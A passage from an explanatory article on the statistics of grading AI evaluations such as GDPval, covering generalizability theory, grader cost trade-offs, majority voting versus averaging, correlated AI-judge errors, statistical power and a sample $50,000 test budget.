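
### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is the branch of measurement theory that splits variance in this way. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and researchers have mostly applied it to exams and psychological tests. A "G study" first estimates how much each source contributes to the variance, and a "D study" then uses those estimates to predict the precision of other designs. For example, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used essays by 30 people, scored by two human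 and seven AI raters, to predict how reliable other combinations of tasks and raters would be.

The theory also covers something that the simple formula leaves out. Some graders favour AI work more than others, on every task they see. If G is the variance of these personal leanings and the test uses m graders in total, each with an equal share of the work, then

variance = B/n + (W − G)/(nk) + G/m

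Adding tasks does not reduce the last term. If graders' personal win rates for the same AI system have a standard deviation of 10 points, G is 0.01, and a test with ten graders has a margin of at least 6.2 points, even with a million tasks. GDPval is less affected because its graders came from 44 occupations.

When a few AI judges do all the grading, their individual leanings can matter more than anything else. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI judges assessed the safety of 141 chatbot responses. Differences between the judges' overall standards accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent. Moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times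 the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats of every judgment would cut it by only 5 percent more, at 120 times the original cost.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of judges, the questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, so adding questions was the best way to reduce it. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the largest source of variance before spending the rest of the budget.

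### What tasks and graders cost

So far each grade has had the same price and each task has been free. On GDPval, a human deliverable costs about $361 and a review about $86, so a task with k graders costs 361 + 86k dollars. To find the best k, multiply this by the variance for one task:

(B + W/k)(361 + 86k)

Two of the terms in this product depend on k. One is 86Bk, which grows with k, and the other is 361W/k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

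k = √((361/86) × (W/B)) ≈ 2.4

Expensive tasks therefore justify more graders, because it would be wasteful to pay for seven hours of professional work and then learn only one person's opinion of it. The last column below shows what happens when seven AI systems share the same human deliverables, as in the GDPval paper:

| Graders per task | Tasks for a 5-point margin | Cost for one AI system | Cost per system, if seven share the human work |
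|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | $172,000 | $53,000 |
| 2 | 272 | $145,000 | $61,000 |
| 3 | 235 | $145,000 | $73,000 |
| 5 | 205 | $162,000 | $99,000 |
| 10 | 182 | $223,000 | $166,000 |

For one AI system, two graders and three are equally good. When three systems share the human work, one grader is slightly cheaper than two. When seven share it, each system's part of the $361 is about $52, the formula gives 0.9 graders, and one grader is cheapest. Using fewer graders would save less if graders ranked several systems' work in one sitting, because each extra review would then cost less than $86.

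GDPval used three graders per output, more than the margin of error alone seems to justify. But with only one grader per output, OpenAI would have had no agreement rate, and so could not have estimated how far noise had pulled the scores toward 50 percent.

### Averaging or voting

Testers who have three verdicts on a pair can average them or take a majority vote. Averaging reduces the margin of error but leaves the bias toward 50 percent unchanged. If each grader's expected win rate for the AI system is 37 percent, the expected average across three graders is also 37 percent.

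A majority vote does reduce the pull, because one grader's mistake no longer decides the result. With three graders, the majority is wrong only if two or three of them are wrong. If they err independently with flip rate e, the probability of this is

3e²(1 − e) + e³

With GDPval's estimated flip rate of about 0.18 for a single grader, a majority vote of three graders would have a flip rate of about 0.08. The attenuation factor would rise from about 0.65 to 0.83, and with five graders it would be 0.92. An AI system with a true win rate of 30 percent would score about 37 percent if the graders' verdicts were averaged, 33 percent with a vote of three and 32 percent with a vote of five.

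A second grader alone doesn't help with this. If the two agree, the verdict is the same as either one's, and if they disagree, there is no majority. But testers can use two graders for every pair and add a third only when the first two disagree. This gives the same result as having all three vote every time, and at GDPval's agreement rate it takes an average of 2.3 grades per pair instead of 3.

The gain from voting depends heavily on whether graders make the same mistakes. All three columns below are consistent with 70.8 percent agreement, near parity and with mistakes that favour neither side overall:

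| Graders voting | Factor if errors are independent | Factor if all graders are fooled on the same 10% of pairs | Factor if all graders guess on the same 58% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

In the middle column, voting can't correct a mistake that all the graders share, so the factor can never exceed 0.80, however many graders take part. In the last column, voting doesn't help at all, because the majority of several random votes is also random. Testers who assumed independent errors there would think three votes had removed about half of the attenuation, when they had removed none.

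AI judges share many errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 AI models label how pairs of sentences relate to each other, on three sets of questions that many people had already answered. Based on how often the models were right or wrong together, all 32 were worth only about two independent votes. The design effect can explain this, because if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of judges are worth only 1/ρ independent ones, which is two at a correlation of 0.5.

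Li and colleagues made small panels slightly more accurate by replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. Human experts may share fewer errors than AI models do, but three partners from the same law firm would probably grade less accurately as a panel than three lawyers from different firms.

Voting also changes what the test measures if graders differ in taste as well as in care. Averaging estimates the preference share, while voting moves the score toward the consensus share. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of experts prefer the professional's work on every task, a vote of three would lower the AI system's score from 40 to 35 percent, and a vote of five to 32 percent.

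### How large a test has to be to find a gap

A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose testers want an 80 percent chance of finding a difference from 50 percent that is significant at the usual 5 percent level. With one grade per task, they need about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5))²

tasks, where w is the win rate they expect to observe. If the true win rate is 40 percent and the graders are perfect, w is 0.40 and the test needs about 194 tasks. With an attenuation factor of 0.645, w is 0.4355 and the test needs about 470.

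The noise multiplies the gap by 0.645. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the test needs about 1/0.645², or 2.4, times as many tasks. Testers can calculate this multiplier directly from the agreement rate, a, as 1/(2a − 1).

| True win rate | Tasks needed, perfect graders | Tasks needed, GDPval's noise |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 783 | about 1,880 |
| 40% | 194 | about 470 |
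| 30% | 47 | about 116 |

Because GDPval's grades are clustered, its 1,980 grades per model give about as much information as 470 independent ones. So GDPval had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model with a true win rate of 40 percent was behind the professionals, and a much smaller chance if the true rate was 45 percent.

More graders reduce the number of tasks. These are the designs that would detect a true win rate of 40 percent with 80 percent power, at GDPval's prices and with independent errors:

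| Design | Tasks | Grades | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 470 | 470 | $210,000 |
| Three graders, averaged | 286 | 858 | $177,000 |
| Three graders, majority vote | 280 | 840 | $173,000 |
| Two graders, with a third for splits | 280 | about 640 | $156,000 |

Voting is hardly more sensitive than averaging. It pulls the score less toward 50 percent, but each majority verdict is a full win or a full loss, so verdicts vary more from task to task than averages do. The saving in the last row comes from skipping the third grader when the first two agree.

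Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates the number of judgments needed for 90 percent power by dividing 2.63 by the square of the observed gap. For the 40 percent example with GDPval's noise, that comes to about 630 judgments. Lee applied the rule to pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. The median gap was 32 points, which takes 26 votes to detect. But for a tenth of the pairs the gap was 8.2 points or less, which takes about 395 votes or more. Lee also proves that when a gap is spread evenly over many types of task, choosing which tasks to grade cannot substantially reduce the number of judgments needed.

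Lee suggests estimating the gap from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, which is risky. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56 percent and leads to a plan for 731 judgments. The pilot's margin of error is about 14 points, so the true gap could easily be twice as large, or zero. It is safer to choose the smallest gap that would matter to the people using the result, and to use the pilot to estimate costs and agreement rates.

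### What researchers have found about items and raters

In 2020, most human evaluations in language research were too small to reliably detect the differences researchers were looking for. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a large 2019 conference. In 69 percent of the experiments people rated 100 items or fewer, and in 57 percent each item had three ratings. The paper also simulated experiments of different sizes, using typical amounts of variation from several large datasets. With three raters and 100 items, an experiment usually had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between systems unless one was better by at least a fifth of the rating scale.

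Card and colleagues also warned that the statistically significant gaps found in small studies tend to be larger than the real ones, because only an unusually large observed gap can reach significance in a small sample. They recommended larger samples, and in particular more raters per item.

Later studies disagree about whether to add items or raters. The best evidence from professional graders favours items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used professional translators to mark errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems. Three translators rated each of 181 documents. The researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling these ratings, and checked how often a repeat study would put the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. For the same number of ratings, rating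 every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They also recommend having the same rater grade every system's version of a document and dividing the work equally among raters.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that testers who want to know which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate should collect one noisy label for each of many examples rather than a majority vote on fewer. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting how a panel of annotators will label emotions in conversations. Spreading the labels over more items worked better at all 15 budget levels, and the difference was significant at 14. On each of the three datasets, an item's first label improved the predictions about three times as much as its second.

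Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated a pool of human raters, a model that answers just as the raters do, and a second model whose answers differ slightly from theirs. They then counted how many ratings it took to show that the first model was better. Five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and when the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than rating more items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this to data with separate categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". On every dataset, 1,000 total ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten ratings per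 item.

The studies conflict mostly because they were trying to measure different things. Homan's team wanted to know how closely a model matches the spread of human opinion on each item, and one or two ratings can't show a spread. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that if the aim is only to match the majority's answer, more items generally help more than more raters. A GDPval win rate is an average over tasks, so the results that favour items are more relevant to it. But all these studies counted only the ratings and treated new items as free. When each human deliverable costs $361, a second grader can be worth paying for even if the goal is an average.

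The advice to add items also has exceptions. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulations while tracking which person gave which rating. On 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, the design that needed the fewest ratings to detect a difference in accuracy still used 40 raters per conversation. On social media comments, where the same raters had labelled every comment in a batch of 20, one rating per comment was best, but the total required rose from 500 to 2,500 once the simulation accounted for the batches. Raters' personal leanings would explain this, since one harsh rater affects all 20 comments in a batch.

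Testers need more graders per task if they want to know who won each one. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings as kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two raters. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively AI systems complete drawings, requires a reliability of 0.75 for each drawing. Using cautious estimates of ρ, it found that it needed 12 raters for creativity and 8 for recognizability. With GDPval's correlation of about 0.42, the same reliability would require five graders per task. An AI company that wants to learn from individual failures might pay for five, but one grader per task would be enough to estimate its average score.

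### A plan for $50,000

Suppose a team has $50,000 to compare one AI system with professional accountants, at GDPval's prices. It could divide the money like this:

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants' deliverables | 80 | $28,880 |
| Two grades for each task | 160 | $13,760 |
| Third grades where the first two split | about 23 | $1,980 |
| Grades on control pairs with planted errors | 40 | $3,440 |
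| Preparing the controls and running the AI system | | $1,940 |

Before collecting any grades, the team writes down the smallest gap it cares about and how it will count ties. It starts with 20 tasks to check that the instructions are clear, grading takes about as long as expected, and graders agree more often than they would by chance. If nothing has to change, those 20 tasks stay in the final results.

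The team should recruit perhaps 16 accountants from different firms as graders, each doing about 14 grades, or 25 hours of work. If the graders' leanings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin around the average of the first two verdicts is about 10 points with 16 graders and about 13 with four. None of the graders should have written any of the 80 deliverables.

The controls are 20 pairs with planted errors, half of them in the AI system's work and half in the accountant's. Two graders judge each pair, which gives 40 judgments. If the graders miss the planted error in 8 of them, the true miss rate is probably between 10 and 35 percent. That range is too wide for a precise correction, but the controls would still expose graders who hardly ever open the spreadsheet.

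If the AI system wins 38 percent of the first two graders' verdicts, the interval is roughly 28 to 48 percent, and the team can say that the accountants are ahead. With 71 percent agreement, the corrected win rate is about 31 percent, with an interval of about 15 to 47 percent. This interval is a little too narrow, because with 80 doubly graded tasks the attenuation factor could be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.78. The team should also report the majority vote, which should be near 35 percent if errors are independent.

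If the AI system wins 50 percent, the team can't claim parity, because the corrected interval would run from about 34 to 66 percent. Even with graders who had no personal leanings, the majority vote would have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if the true win rate was about 31 percent or lower, or 69 percent or higher. To detect smaller gaps, a team would need to raise more money or find cheaper tasks before it starts. Testing a second AI system on the same 80 tasks would cost only about $16,000 more, because the team would already have paid for the accountants' work.
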